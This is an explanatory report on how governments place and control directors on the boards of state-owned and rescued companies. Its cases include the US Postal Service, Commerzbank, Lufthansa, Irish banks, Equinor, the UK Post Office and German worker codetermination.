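*USPS Board of Governors Nominations* (2026), from the postal supervisors' association NAPS, lists Trump's four nominees as Anthony Lomangino, Jeffrey Brodsky, William Gallo and Robert Steffens. The San Juan Daily Star reported that confirming them would give the board a majority loyal to Trump. The law requires the President to consult both parties' leaders in Congress about nominees, but Trump had refused to consult the minority party, according to a July 2026 letter to the chairman of the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs.

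The governors also face pressure over elections. On 31 March 2026 Trump ordered the Postal Service to withhold mail ballots from voters whose eligibility it could not confirm in a federal database. Lower courts ruled against key parts of the order. Krishnamoorthi, a Democratic congressman, then asked the governors to dismiss the postmaster general, David Steiner, for continuing to carry out the order. The Supreme Court has since let the administration proceed with plans to restrict mail voting, according to The San Juan Daily Star. Governors with secure seats could refuse either the congressman or the President, but if the President can dismiss them at will, they risk losing their seats by refusing him.

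The White House sought to influence the governors even when their seats were secure. The same newspaper reported that Trump took an unusually active role in directing them to choose Steiner in 2025, more than a year before *Slaughter*.

### The Corporation for Public Broadcasting

The President's power to remove directors was less clear at the Corporation for Public Broadcasting, which distributed federal money to television and radio stations. Congress had set it up as a private non-profit company and declared that it was not a government agency, but the President appointed its directors with the Senate's consent. In April 2025 Trump told three of its five directors that he had dismissed them. They sued, arguing that his power over executive officials did not extend to a private company. The government relied on the presumption that the power to appoint includes the power to remove.

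That June a federal judge refused to block the dismissals while the case continued. Congress withdrew the corporation's funding in July, and the corporation began to close before any appeals court had settled the question. *Slaughter* does not settle it either, because the Court did not rule on bodies without executive power.

A law that lets the President appoint directors to a private board should therefore specify how those directors can be removed. The charters of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac allowed such directors to be removed only for good cause. *Slaughter* does not clearly prevent Congress from writing such a rule again for directors who exercise no executive power.

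### How much protection costs

Critics of protecting directors from removal usually complain that nobody can correct the directors' mistakes. Many Democrats wanted President Joe Biden to remove Louis DeJoy, who became postmaster general in June 2020 and cut services shortly before that year's election. Biden could dismiss neither DeJoy nor the governors who had the power to remove him. The law delayed Biden's majority on the board, but by 2022 he had appointed five of the nine governors. The board still kept DeJoy, who retired in March 2025.

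The Postal Service's nine governors serve seven-year terms, so about five seats fall vacant during a four-year presidency, enough for a majority. TVA's nine directors serve five-year terms, so about seven seats open in the same period. If the Senate confirms the nominees, a President can therefore reshape either board within one term without dismissing anyone.

The power to remove directors at will mainly lets a President act sooner, which is valuable if directors are incompetent or dishonest. It also lets a President put pressure on other directors, as Trump did openly in 2020 when he threatened to dismiss more of TVA's board. Directors who know this may avoid decisions that would anger the White House, and this avoidance would not show up in court cases or news reports.

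## State seats at rescued companies in Germany and Ireland

A government that rescues a failing company may have only days to decide what it wants in return for its money, whereas Congress had time to design the boards of TVA, Amtrak and the Postal Service. The government can ask for board seats, voting shares, or conditions in the rescue contract, such as a limit on executives' pay. Germany took all three at Commerzbank in 2009 and at the airline Lufthansa in 2020. Ireland began by placing directors on the boards of banks whose debts it had guaranteed in 2008.

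### Commerzbank after the 2009 rescue

Commerzbank, Germany's second-largest private-sector bank, was buying a big rival, Dresdner Bank, when the financial crisis struck. SoFFin, the government's new bank rescue fund, gave Commerzbank €8.2 billion. In January 2009 the government promised €10 billion more and took 25% of the bank plus one share. This was the government's first stake in a major private bank, according to DW's *Stake in Commerzbank* (2009).

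Only about a tenth of the €18.2 billion the state put into Commerzbank went on shares, and all of the state's votes came from those shares. Commerzbank (2009) reported in June that SoFFin had bought about 295 million new shares at €6 each, for around €1.8 billion. Another €8.2 billion was a second silent participation, a form of capital that earns interest but carries no vote.

Those votes mattered because a German company needs a three-quarters majority of its shareholders to merge, issue new shares or change its by-laws. With just over a quarter, the state could block any of these alone. Shareholders rarely vote on management decisions, so a Spiegel article republished by Property Week overstated the stake's power when it claimed that Berlin could block every major decision by the managers. The state also got two representatives on the supervisory board, which now has twenty members, half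 of them chosen by the workforce.

Because the board's deliberations are secret, outsiders know little about what the state's two nominees argued for. The main decisions on pay and strategy came from outside the board, and the government did not need a seat on it for any of them. The rescue fund's rules limited each executive's pay to €500,000 a year. The European Commission, which must approve state aid, made the bank agree to sell its property lender, Eurohypo. In 2019 the finance ministry encouraged merger talks with Deutsche Bank, which failed.

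The nominees may have had more influence over who ran the bank. In July 2020 the chief executive and the chairman announced their resignations after Cerberus, an American investment firm with a large stake, attacked the bank's performance. The supervisory board elected Hans-Jörg Vetter, a former head of a state-owned regional bank, as chairman. Commerzbank (2020) did not mention the government in its announcement, but according to press reports at the time, the government backed Vetter and Cerberus opposed him. Under Vetter, the board hired a new chief executive from Deutsche Bank. The two nominees could vote on both appointments, though the board would probably have listened to the government anyway, as the bank's largest shareholder.

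### The UniCredit takeover

Later share issues reduced the state's holding in Commerzbank to well under a quarter, so it lost its power to block major changes. In September 2024 the government sold another 4.5% of the bank in a quick auction. The Italian bank UniCredit outbid everyone else and bought all the shares on offer, bringing its stake to about 9%. The state kept about 12%, which has since grown to just over 13% because Commerzbank has been buying back its own shares.

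UniCredit kept building its stake in Commerzbank and had effective control by July 2026. The German government called the approach hostile and unacceptable, according to Daily Sabah's *Germany, UniCredit reach agreement on Commerzbank takeover*. But each shareholder decides whether to sell in a takeover bid, so the government could not stop it with a 13% holding and two supervisory board members. The European Central Bank approved the takeover in October, according to The Irish Times' *UniCredit close to completing takeover of Commerzbank after ECB green light* (2026).

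On 19 November the finance minister, Lars Klingbeil, dropped the government's opposition and his demand for two government representatives on the new supervisory board. UniCredit would instead propose two independent members who knew the German market and the bank. In return, UniCredit's chief executive, Andrea Orcel, made eight commitments in a letter, including that Commerzbank would remain a listed company based in Frankfurt and lend more to small and medium-sized firms.

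The Irish Times' *Italian wile trumps German ineptitude to secure Commerzbank deal* (2026) calls the lending promise aspirational rather than legally binding. The letter does not rule out compulsory redundancies, and Orcel plans to cut about 7,000 jobs. The article also cites the Frankfurter Allgemeine, a conservative daily, which blamed the takeover on a lack of ambition among Commerzbank's executives a decade ago and said that the state, as a major shareholder, shared the responsibility. If that is right, the state's nominees did not get the bank to change course while it grew weak, and perhaps did not try.

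Later in November UniCredit asked to replace nine of the ten shareholder representatives and make Orcel chairman, according to Hindustan Times' *UniCredit seeks Commerzbank shake-up, proposes CEO Andrea Orcel as chairman*. The finance ministry said it would support UniCredit's two independent candidates. A fund manager at the investment firm Deka objected that only 30% of the board would be independent and said at least half should be, according to the Greek news site newmoney's *UniCredit*. Orcel wants shareholders to vote in the first quarter of 2027. UniCredit's stake is close to 50%, so the government could not keep its own representatives on the board even if it wanted to.

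The German government still owns Commerzbank shares worth more than €5 billion at the bank's recent valuation of €41 billion. Klingbeil has not said whether or when it will sell them, according to UA.News' *Germany agrees UniCredit terms for Commerzbank takeover*.

### Lufthansa in 2020

The pandemic grounded most of Lufthansa's aircraft in spring 2020. In May the government's Economic Stabilisation Fund approved a package of €9 billion, mostly silent participations and a loan of up to €3 billion from a state-owned development bank and private lenders. The fund also took 20% of the shares for about €300 million, paying €2.56 each when they were trading at around €8.

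Business Traveller reported in *Lufthansa secures state bailout of 9 billion euros* (2020) that the fund had agreed to use its votes at Lufthansa only in a takeover bid. In that case, it could also raise its holding to just over 25%, enough to block a merger. The government later lost this kind of contest at Commerzbank.

The contract also gave the government a say over two supervisory board seats, one of them with a place on the audit committee. The government's choice was limited because Lufthansa's chairman, Karl-Ludwig Kley, had the right to propose the candidates, whom the government then confirmed, according to AviTrader's *Change in the Supervisory Board of Deutsche Lufthansa AG*. The seats went to Angela Titzrath, who ran Hamburg's port operator, and Michael Kerkloh, a former head of Munich Airport. Both were experienced transport executives rather than civil servants who might have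 reported to a minister. Two existing members stepped down to make room for them, according to Lufthansa Group's *Change in the Supervisory Board of Deutsche Lufthansa AG*.

Most of what the government wanted was in the contract:

- Lufthansa would pay no dividends and would limit its managers' pay.
- If it failed to pay interest on the silent participations, the fund could take another 5% of the shares from 2024 and a further 5% from 2026, according to AIN's *Lufthansa gets government support package* (2020).
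- Once Lufthansa had repaid the silent participations, the fund would sell all its shares by the end of 2023, provided it got at least €2.56 a share plus 12% interest a year. These terms appear in Lufthansa Group's *Economic Stabilization Fund approves Lufthansa's stabilization package* (2020).

The European Commission added the condition that Lufthansa give up take-off and landing slots at Frankfurt and Munich to competitors. The supervisory board at first objected that this would weaken both hubs, but accepted the condition on 1 June, according to Lufthansa Group's *Lufthansa Supervisory Board approves stabilization measures* (2020). The government did not yet have any directors on the board.

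Lufthansa had good reason to repay quickly, because it could not pay dividends until it did and the interest rate rose over time. It repaid the last of the silent participations in November 2021. The fund sold its remaining shares in September 2022, more than a year before the deadline. In total, it received about €1.07 billion for shares that had cost about €306 million, a gain of roughly €760 million. Part of that gain came at the expense of Lufthansa's other shareholders, since the fund had bought new shares at a third of the market price.

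### Ireland's public interest directors

In September 2008 the Irish government guaranteed the deposits and debts of the country's main banks. The guarantee scheme allowed the finance minister, Brian Lenihan, to have public interest directors placed on their boards. He drew up a list of candidates, and each bank's board formally appointed people from it. The table lists the appointed directors, with the fees reported in The Irish Times' *Public interest directors say they were never given any guidelines by minister*.

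| Bank | Director | Earlier career | Fees, 2009 to 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allied Irish Banks (AIB) | Dick Spring | Deputy prime minister | €132,000 |
| AIB | Declan Collier | Chief executive of Dublin's airport authority | €140,000 |
| Anglo Irish Bank | Alan Dukes | Finance minister | €379,000 |
| Bank of Ireland | Tom Considine | Top civil servant at the finance department | €259,000 |
| Bank of Ireland | Joe Walsh | Agriculture minister | €238,000 |
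| EBS | Ann Riordan | Head of Microsoft Ireland | €82,000 |
| EBS | Anthony Spollen | Head of internal audit at AIB | €81,000 |
| Permanent TSB | Margaret Hayes | Top civil servant for tourism and trade | €205,000 |
| Permanent TSB | Ray MacSharry | Finance minister and EU commissioner | €181,000 |

Dukes earned more than the others partly because he became Anglo Irish Bank's chairman in June 2010. Four of the nine were former ministers and two had run government departments, so they knew how the state worked. But only one of the nine, Spollen, had made his career in banking.

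The public interest directors at first owed the usual director's duty to their bank. While they were in office, section 48 of a 2010 law gave every director of the rescued banks an overriding duty to the public interest. Michael Noonan, who became finance minister in 2011, argued in a written answer to parliament, *Public Interest Directors Responsibilities* (Oireachtas, 2013), that the public interest directors did not need a formal line to the minister or his department because the whole board now had to serve the public. He added that they served at his request and that the government could ask them to step down.

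This is close to the law for a public benefit corporation, and it resolved the conflict of loyalty that troubled the Delaware court in the Footprint case. But it also left the public interest directors without a distinct role. Bank of Ireland's chief executive, Richie Boucher, told a parliamentary committee that they differed from the other directors only in that shareholders did not elect them.

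### What the directors told parliament

The committee questioned the directors over several days in December 2012. It was the first time they had reported to the state since taking up their posts, according to the Irish Examiner's *Banks’ public interest directors to face Dáil grilling*. In the transcript of the Bank of Ireland session, the Oireachtas' *Role and Contribution of Public Interest Directors in Financial Institutions* (2012), Walsh said that Lenihan had told him informally to look after the state's investment and see that the bank repaid it. Neither he nor Considine had received written terms of reference or made a formal report to the minister, the finance department or the central bank.

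Walsh considered himself accountable to the minister but had never met Noonan about the bank. Noonan preferred to deal with the banks' chairmen, and his officials met senior managers every month under agreements called Relationship Frameworks. The department therefore got its regular information from the managers the directors were supposed to oversee. Ciarán Lynch, the committee's chairman, interpreted the law to mean that the directors owed their duty to the minister on behalf of the state.

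Noonan told the Oireachtas (2012) that the directors had attended meetings with his finance department officials in 2011 and 2012, although the officials did not hold separate meetings with them. Spring appeared before the committee with another AIB director, Michael Somers. The government had nominated Somers separately from the public interest directors, under the terms of its €3.5 billion investment in AIB, although RTÉ called him one.

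The hardest questions were about bonuses. Pearse Doherty, an opposition member, said that Bank of Ireland had paid staff more than €66 million in bonuses between September 2008 and December 2010, in breach of the guarantee's terms, and had then given the finance minister false information about them. Walsh had sat on the bank's pay committee since January 2009. Doherty asked him several times whether he had known about the bonuses or objected to them. Walsh replied that he had worked to correct the parliamentary record once he became aware of the issue, and that the bank now complied fully with the minister's rules. He did not say that he had objected while the bank was making the payments.

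Members also criticised the directors for helping to choose Boucher in February 2009, weeks after they joined the board. He was already a senior executive at the bank, and one member blamed him for its 100% mortgages, which covered the full price of a home. Both directors had interviewed him, and the board's decision was unanimous. Considine said the bank's recovery had vindicated the choice. At AIB, Spring and Collier had approved a €3 million payoff for a former chief executive, and the independent member Shane Ross called them "dummies" for it, according to BreakingNews.ie.

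Another dispute was about what the public interest required. Parliament was passing a law to help people with debts they could not repay, and Boucher had ruled out debt forgiveness. When the committee asked whether they agreed with him, Considine and Walsh at first said only that the bank would obey the law, but they eventually accepted that it would have to write off debts it could not recover. Considine ranked repaying the taxpayer and stabilising the banks above the interests of particular groups, such as mortgage borrowers, while committee members were mostly thinking of constituents in arrears. Forgiving debt would delay repayment to the taxpayer, and no minister had told the directors how to weigh the two aims.

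Considine had the strongest claim to have made a difference. He led a group of directors who redesigned Bank of Ireland's risk management, and then chaired the risk committee that the board created in 2009 on the group's advice. Two consultancies later reviewed the arrangements favourably. The central bank was demanding similar reforms at the time, so many of the changes might have happened without him. He admitted he could only speculate about whether another director would have taken the same interest.

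MacSharry was more critical of the role. He agreed with a member that the lack of a distinct line to the minister was a flaw, according to RTÉ's *MacSharry accepts Permanent TSB public interest role has 'flaws'*. He said the directors could "influence rather than dictate" and could not speak publicly after a board meeting. He had never pushed his views to a vote. The justice minister, Alan Shatter, called MacSharry's comments on the new debt law "seriously out of touch", according to The Journal's *PTSB hits back after Shatter's criticism of 'out of touch' MacSharry*. Two members at the Bank of Ireland hearing said the directors had "gone native".

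Noonan met the boards of three banks in January 2013, with five public interest directors present, but had no plans to meet them regularly, according to the Oireachtas' *Banking Sector Regulation* (2013). Two months later, Hayes and MacSharry announced that they would leave Permanent TSB's board. By November 2017, only one public interest director remained, at Bank of Ireland, a minister told the Oireachtas (2017).

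### Seats, shares and conditions

Conditions attached to the rescue money gave both governments most of their influence. The pay limits at Commerzbank and Lufthansa came from those conditions, as did Lufthansa's dividend freeze and the state's profitable exit. When Walsh defended Bank of Ireland's record on pay, he cited its compliance with the minister's subscription agreement and a later letter. The state's directors may also have had influence, since persuasion inside a boardroom leaves little public evidence, but nobody has pointed to a major decision at any of these companies that a state nominee reversed.

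Shares mattered in two situations. With more than a quarter of the shares, the state could block a merger or a new share issue, and a large holding meant that the finance ministry's views were considered when a company chose its leaders. Ireland made less use of its shares than it could have. By 2012 it owned nearly all of AIB but only 15% of Bank of Ireland, yet Noonan used the same kind of framework agreement for both. The US government was similarly restrained with its stakes in GM, AIG and Citigroup, and promised to stay out of daily management.

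Rescue conditions have weaknesses that a director could in principle make up for. They cover only what the government's lawyers thought of in advance, and they normally end when the company repays the money. Someone also has to check that the company is complying. At Bank of Ireland, a public interest director sat on the committee that oversaw pay, yet according to Doherty the bank broke its conditions for two years. A director with written instructions and a named official to call might have caught this sooner. German law partly allows for such contact by relaxing the duty of secrecy for certain directors whom public bodies put forward.

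UniCredit, Commerzbank's new owner, has made promises that no court is likely to enforce. The German government has given up the two board seats from which its nominees could have monitored whether UniCredit keeps those promises. The government still holds its Commerzbank shares, but UniCredit has already offered to support their sale.

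## Choosing directors of state-owned companies at arm's length

Germany planned from the start to sell its Lufthansa shares, but many governments own companies they don't intend to sell, so ministers have decades in which to misuse them. A minister can give board seats to party allies. A minister can also phone the chief executive, with no record of the call, and ask for a depot to stay open until after an election at the company's cost.

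Arm's-length nomination is meant to stop ministers from choosing favourites by having a professional process select the directors. Directors who don't owe their seats to a minister should also find it easier to refuse when one telephones with a request. Gutiérrez Urtiaga and Menozzi, in *Board Composition and Performance in State-Owned Enterprises*, call the underlying difficulty a "double agency" problem. Shareholders in a private firm worry that managers will serve themselves, while the public, which ultimately owns a state company, must also worry about the politician who oversees the managers.

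### What the OECD recommends

The main international standard is the OECD's non-binding *Recommendation of the Council on Guidelines on Corporate Governance of State-Owned Enterprises* (2015), revised in May 2024. The OECD wants each government to put one body in charge of its shares and have that body run a structured search for directors, starting from a written profile of the skills the board lacks. It suggests using nomination committees, advertisements and a database of candidates, and publishing the nominees' backgrounds before shareholders vote.

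The rules on who may serve depend on the person's power over the company. Ministers, heads of regulatory agencies and their deputies should not sit on boards, nor should other politicians who can materially affect a company's operating conditions. Politicians of this kind should wait a fixed period after leaving office before joining a board. Civil servants may serve if they are qualified and follow rules on conflicts of interest, but they should have no part in regulating the same company. They have the same legal duties as other directors.

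The OECD also wants governments to act as shareholders rather than managers. They should vote at the general meeting or explain why they have not. If a government wants a company to keep an unprofitable rural service, for example, it should make that a published objective for the whole board instead of passing the message through a friendly director. Routine contact should go through the chair, with accurate records kept. The board should choose the chief executive, and the government should remove directors only for good cause and without regard to elections. TVA does not meet this last standard, because the US President can dismiss its directors at will.

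Too much distance is also a danger. The OECD warns that a passive owner gives managers more room to serve themselves, especially as state companies rarely face the threat of takeover or bankruptcy. Its earlier report on more than 30 economies, *Boards of Directors of State-Owned Enterprises*, concluded that efforts to shield boards from political intervention, which the OECD had itself promoted, had generally worked, though more remained to be done.

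### How Equinor gets a director

Norway owns 67% of Equinor, an oil and gas company listed in Oslo and New York. Equinor's *2025 Board statement on corporate governance* describes a process with several stages:

1. The shareholders' meeting elects a nomination committee of four, normally for two years.
2. On the committee's advice, the meeting also elects 12 of the 18 members of the corporate assembly, which supervises the board. Employees elect the other six.
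3. The committee invites large shareholders to propose directors, takes suggestions from all shareholders through an electronic mailbox, reads the board's annual evaluation and interviews every sitting director. The chair and chief executive attend at least one of its meetings but have no vote.
4. The committee recommends candidates, with reasons, and the corporate assembly elects them. Directors usually serve for one year at a time. Three of the current eleven represent employees.

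The nomination committee met 19 times in 2025, more often than the board. On 19 November it recommended Jarle Roth, who had run several Norwegian companies, for an election a week later, according to Equinor (2025). Roth had previously chaired both the committee and the corporate assembly, an example of how a process that keeps politicians out can still draw on a small circle of people who know one another.

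The state does not appoint any directors, but it keeps much of its control. An official from the Ministry of Trade, Industry and Fisheries, which manages the state's shares, sits on the nomination committee. Another member manages investments for Folketrygdfondet, the national insurance fund, which owns a further 3%. At the shareholders' meeting, the state has enough votes to choose all 12 of the corporate assembly members whom shareholders elect. But a minister would find it hard to install an ally quietly, because that would mean either persuading the committee or voting down its candidates in front of the other shareholders.

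Under Norwegian law, a minister's telephone call to a state-owned company also has little legal force. The Norwegian Government's *How state ownership is exercised* explains that a minister has authority over a company only through the general meeting. The meeting can instruct the board, but the state is cautious about using this power on individual matters because doing so would make it less clear who was responsible for the decision and could make the state liable for the result. The minister might also have to answer to parliament for a choice that normally belongs to the board.

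The ministry holds quarterly meetings with companies, where it may ask questions and give opinions. The government describes these opinions as input rather than orders, but directors may find the distinction less clear because the owner can replace them the following year.

A civil servant cannot join a company's board if their ministry or agency regularly handles matters important to that company or its industry. This rule is meant to avoid conflicts of interest and protect trust in the civil service's decisions. Ministers and their political colleagues generally cannot hold directorships at all, and members of parliament should not join the boards of companies that parliament oversees unless they are unlikely to stand for re-election.

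These limits mostly apply to people in office. In 2022 Equinor's nomination committee recommended Haakon Bruun-Hanssen, Norway's chief of defence until 2020, for the board (Equinor, 2022). He was to replace Bjørn Tore Godal, a former foreign and defence minister who had been a director since 2010.

### Wholly owned companies and the Swedish process

Equinor has private shareholders who can complain if the state abuses its position, but many state companies do not. In October 2022 the Norwegian state wholly or partly owned 70 companies through 12 ministries, according to the Norwegian Ministry of Trade, Industry and Fisheries' *New report to the Storting on state ownership* (2022). At a wholly owned limited company, the general meeting elects the shareholders' directors directly, so the responsible minister in effect chooses them. The ministry meets those directors each year as part of its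 assessment of the board.

Sweden more openly handles the selection of directors for wholly state-owned companies, such as the power producer Vattenfall, within government. Swedish listed companies have nomination committees made up mainly of large shareholders' representatives. A company with one shareholder does not need to reconcile several owners' views, so a specialist unit in the Government Offices, which house the ministries, does the work instead. Its staff compare the skills on each board with the company's plans, look for candidates to fill the gaps, and publish the nominations before the general meeting.

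| | Equinor | Wholly owned Norwegian company | Wholly owned Swedish company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who looks for candidates | Nomination committee | Usually the ministry that owns it | Specialist government unit |
| Who elects the shareholders' directors | Corporate assembly | General meeting, where the minister votes | General meeting, where the government votes |
| Can officials who manage the state's shares join the board? | No | No | Yes |

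The last row shows the biggest difference. Sweden often puts one of the unit's own officials on a board, without a director's fee, alongside members recruited from business. The state also expects the chair to consult it before the board takes especially important decisions, such as a large acquisition. This gives the Swedish government a board member who knows what the owner wants and hears the discussion firsthand. Norway gives this up to keep responsibility clear, so that no ministry official has voted for an investment that turns out badly.

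### Politicians on Italian boards

The best-known evidence on political directors comes from Italy, where local authorities owned many water, gas, electricity and waste companies. In *Board composition, political connections, and performance in state-owned enterprises*, Menozzi, Gutiérrez Urtiaga and Vannoni (2012) collected data on 1,630 directors of 114 local utilities between 1994 and 2004. Legal changes in those years pushed many of the companies to take a new corporate form and let in private investors, so the make-up of boards varied.

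Politically connected directors dominated these boards. Vannoni and his co-authors found that these directors increased the number of people the utilities employed, by a statistically significant amount, and worsened the utilities' performance. This is what one would expect if politicians used the companies to provide jobs for voters.

A mayor might reasonably want a utility to employ extra people in a town with high unemployment, and a measure of company performance would not count the benefit. But residents would pay for the extra jobs through their bills or taxes, probably without knowing it. The OECD advises publishing such objectives and their cost, which would at least let residents decide whether the policy was worth the money.

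It is also hard to tell what caused what. Politicians may have been keenest to join utilities that were already overstaffed, or private investors may have avoided those companies and left the politicians in place. A change in the law offers a better test. *Board composition and performance of state-owned enterprises* (Baltrunaite, Cannella and colleagues, 2025) uses an Italian reform meant to bring more women onto boards and reduce the movement of people between politics and state companies. The reform applied to companies that public bodies controlled but not to those in which they held only a minority stake, so the researchers could compare changes in the two groups.

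This deals with much of the problem of overstaffed firms attracting politicians, because the law chose which companies had to change. However, the law sought both more women and fewer former politicians on boards. Any difference in performance could come from either change, or from having more new directors, so even this design cannot isolate the effect of removing politicians.

### The official on the Post Office board

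The British government wholly owns the Post Office, and self-employed subpostmasters run most of its branches. From 1999 the branches used Fujitsu's Horizon accounting software, which sometimes showed shortfalls that did not exist. The Post Office told subpostmasters to make up the shortfalls and prosecuted hundreds of them for theft or false accounting. Courts convicted more than 900 people in cases involving Horizon, including some brought by other authorities.

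Ministers at first treated their distance from the Post Office as a reason not to look into complaints about its Horizon software. In May 2010 Alan Bates, a former subpostmaster who led the campaign against the Post Office, asked to meet the minister responsible, Ed Davey. Davey declined, replying that Horizon was an operational matter for the company, with which the government had an arm's-length relationship. The two men met later that year, but the Post Office continued to defend the software.

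When the Post Office separated from Royal Mail in 2012, the government placed an official on the Post Office's board from the Shareholder Executive, which managed the state's holdings and became part of UK Government Investments (UKGI) in 2016. Susannah Storey held the seat until 2014, Richard Callard until 2018 and Tom Cooper until 2023. All three later gave evidence to the public inquiry into the Post Office scandal, led by the retired judge Sir Wyn Williams.

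In July 2013 Second Sight, a forensic accounting firm hired by the Post Office, reported that it had found no evidence of system-wide problems with Horizon, but that two defects had affected 76 branches. The minutes of that month's board meeting record directors' concern that the review might expose the company to claims of wrongful prosecution. In April 2014 Callard sat on a small board committee that discussed reducing Second Sight's role in investigating subpostmasters' complaints. The Post Office ended the firm's work in 2015.

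Two important documents did not reach the board. One was the barrister Simon Clarke's advice to the Post Office in July 2013 that a Fujitsu engineer who had given expert evidence in its prosecutions had failed to disclose bugs he knew about. This cast doubt on past convictions. Directors told the inquiry that nobody had shown them the advice. They had an obvious interest in saying so, but the company's lawyers had handled the matter, and the minutes contain no sign that the board discussed it.

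The second document was a review by another barrister, Jonathan Swift. Baroness Neville-Rolfe, who became the minister responsible in 2015, was not satisfied with her officials' assurances about Horizon and asked the Post Office's new chairman, Tim Parker, to take a fresh look. Parker commissioned Swift, who in February 2016 recommended further work on several points, including whether Fujitsu could alter branch accounts remotely. Parker withheld the report from the rest of the board on the advice of the company's top lawyer, who was concerned about legal privilege. He sent the minister a letter summarising his conclusions. Callard and Neville-Rolfe knew a review was under way, but neither received the report, and the government did not obtain it until 2020.

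Ministers mostly heard the company's version of events, because officials at the Shareholder Executive drafted their briefings and relied on the Post Office for much of the content. In July 2013 Jo Swinson, then the minister, spoke to Parliament about Second Sight's findings and stressed that the accountants had found no system-wide problems. A minister might reasonably have assumed that an official on the board had checked this, so having one there may have made the company's assurances more convincing but no more reliable.

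Bates and 554 others had sued the Post Office, and in 2018 the company and the government agreed a protocol for sharing information about the case. In March 2019 the judge ruled against the Post Office on the terms of its contracts with subpostmasters. The board decided to ask him to step down from the case for alleged bias, one of its most criticised decisions. Cooper did not vote, because it would have been awkward for a government representative to help decide whether to challenge a judge. The application failed, and in December the same judge found that Horizon had contained bugs capable of causing false shortfalls.

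### Changes after the scandal

In 2020 the government and the Post Office agreed a framework document setting out their responsibilities to each other. UKGI also gave its board representatives more training and support, and it still has a seat on the Post Office's board.

In 2021 subpostmasters elected two of their own, Saf Ismail and Elliot Jacobs, to the Post Office board. Unlike any of the government's representatives, they knew from daily experience how branches worked. Their election by the people the company had harmed gave them a strong claim to be heard, but managers and other directors did not have to listen, and both men told the inquiry in 2024 that they had felt sidelined.

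### What better selection could have done

The three officials were not political cronies. Cooper, for example, had a long career in investment banking before he joined UKGI. All three would probably have met the OECD's test for civil servants, so a fairer selection process for their seat would have changed little.

A better analysis of the board's skills might have helped more. The Post Office recruited its outside directors mainly from business and finance but, unusually, brought its own criminal prosecutions. A nomination committee working from a written list of the company's risks might have looked for someone who understood criminal evidence. That person would have been more likely to ask, in July 2013, what the accountants' findings meant for people already convicted, and whether the company had taken legal advice on that question.

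Such a director would still have needed the lawyers to answer honestly. The Italian results suggest that keeping politicians off boards can help with overstaffing and similar favours, which stem from directors' motives. The bigger problem at the Post Office was how much directors knew and whether they pressed for more information. The government could have dealt with that directly by requiring the company's lawyers to give the whole board any advice that cast doubt on a conviction, and by telling its own representative when to alert a minister.

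Norway's rules would have kept Storey, Callard and Cooper off the board because their employer managed the government's stake. That would have removed the false reassurance of having an official on the board. But the ministry would have depended on regular meetings with the chair and managers, and at the Post Office the chair held back the Swift review.

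## Worker directors under codetermination

The two subpostmasters who joined the Post Office board in 2021 were a rarity in Britain, but German workers have had a legal right to elect some company directors, known as codetermination, for more than seventy years. There is better evidence on codetermination than on any other way of putting outsiders on boards, because economists can compare hundreds of firms that have worker directors with hundreds of similar firms that don't.

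### What German law requires

West Germany's parliament passed the first of the current laws in 1951, for coal, iron and steel. Many industrialists had collaborated with the Nazis, which strengthened the unions' claim to a say, and some owners preferred sharing their boards to nationalisation, as in Britain. A 1952 law gave workers a third of the board seats at other companies. The Social Democrats and the largest unions opposed it because they thought it favoured owners. In 1976 parliament raised the share to half at the biggest companies.

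| Company | Workers' share of the supervisory board | Can the shareholders' directors outvote them? |
|---|---|---|
| 501 to 2,000 employees | One third | Yes, by two to one |
| More than 2,000 employees | Half | Yes, with the chair's second vote |
| Coal, iron and steel, more than 1,000 employees | Half, apart from one neutral member | Only if the neutral member agrees |

The current law, the *Drittelbeteiligungsgesetz* (2004, English text at worker-participation.eu), also applies the one-third rule to cooperatives and some mutual insurers. The *Co-determination Law* (1951, text at German History in Documents and Images) sets the threshold for coal and steel. Only about thirty companies still fall under the 1951 law.

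Employees elect their directors by secret ballot and can remove one early only with three quarters of the votes cast. At companies with more than 2,000 employees, unions nominate some of the candidates, and senior executives get at least one of the workers' seats. On a board of twenty, the workers' directors are seven employees and three union nominees. All ten have the same duties as the shareholders' directors and receive the same papers.

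### How a tied vote ends

Suppose the managers of a company with 10,000 employees want to close a factory, and the company's by-laws require the supervisory board's consent. The ten shareholder directors vote yes and the ten worker directors vote no, so the motion fails.

The board can then vote again on the same question. If the result is still ten to ten, the chair has a second vote, and the closure passes by eleven to ten. IG Metall, Germany's largest union, concludes that shareholders always have one more vote when the board is tied. The chair almost always comes from the shareholders' side. Electing a chair takes a two-thirds majority, and if no candidate gets it, the shareholders' directors choose the chair and the worker directors choose the deputy.

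Since a tie defeats a motion, the second vote is useful only for passing one. The workers can stop the closure if one shareholders' director changes sides, which makes the vote eleven to nine against. They can also lose without a tie if the senior executive on their side votes with the managers.

If worker and shareholder directors split evenly on the board of a coal or steel company, the neutral member would decide. EBSCO describes a board of eleven with five members on each side. On the workers' side, the works council chose two, unions chose two, and a government agency chose one to represent the public. Employees elect works councils at each workplace, separately from the board. Each side has to persuade someone else to vote with it, whereas at other large companies the shareholders' directors can prevail by voting together.

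### Companies founded before and after August 1994

The effects of worker directors are hard to measure because companies that have them are usually larger and older than companies that don't. A political compromise in 1994 created an unusually good test. Until then, nearly every German stock corporation had to give workers a third of the board seats, however few people it employed. The government wanted to end this requirement for stock corporations with up to 500 employees, but the opposition wanted to keep it, so they agreed to exempt only those incorporated on or after 10 August 1994. Older companies had to keep their worker directors and could not avoid the requirement by reincorporating.

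In *Labor in the Boardroom*, Jäger, Schoefer and Heining (2019) compared the wages of stock corporations founded in the two years before the cut-off with those of stock corporations founded in the two years after, using social security records. They also compared limited liability companies founded in the same periods, whose rules had not changed, because if older firms paid more regardless of the law, the difference would appear there too. Among small listed companies, workers held 29% of board seats at the older firms and about 3% at the newer ones, which confirmed that the law had changed the boards.

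Worker directors made no detectable difference to pay. In the main comparison, estimates of the effect on average wages ranged from a 1.2% fall to a 2.5% rise, well within the margin of error. After adjusting for differences in who each firm employed, the economists could rule out a rise of more than about 4%, whereas union members in the United States typically earn 10% to 20% more than similar non-members. Pay was no more equal within the firms, and workers received no larger share of what they produced.

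The finding on investment was more surprising, because the influential hold-up theory predicts that owners will invest less if workers have more power. Suppose a machine costs €100,000, has no resale value and will bring in €110,000. If workers can bargain for a fifth of that once the machine is running, the owners get back only €88,000, so they don't buy it. It would have to bring in €125,000 for them to break even. In 1979 the economists Michael Jensen and William Meckling predicted that codetermination would shrink the country's stock of capital in this way.

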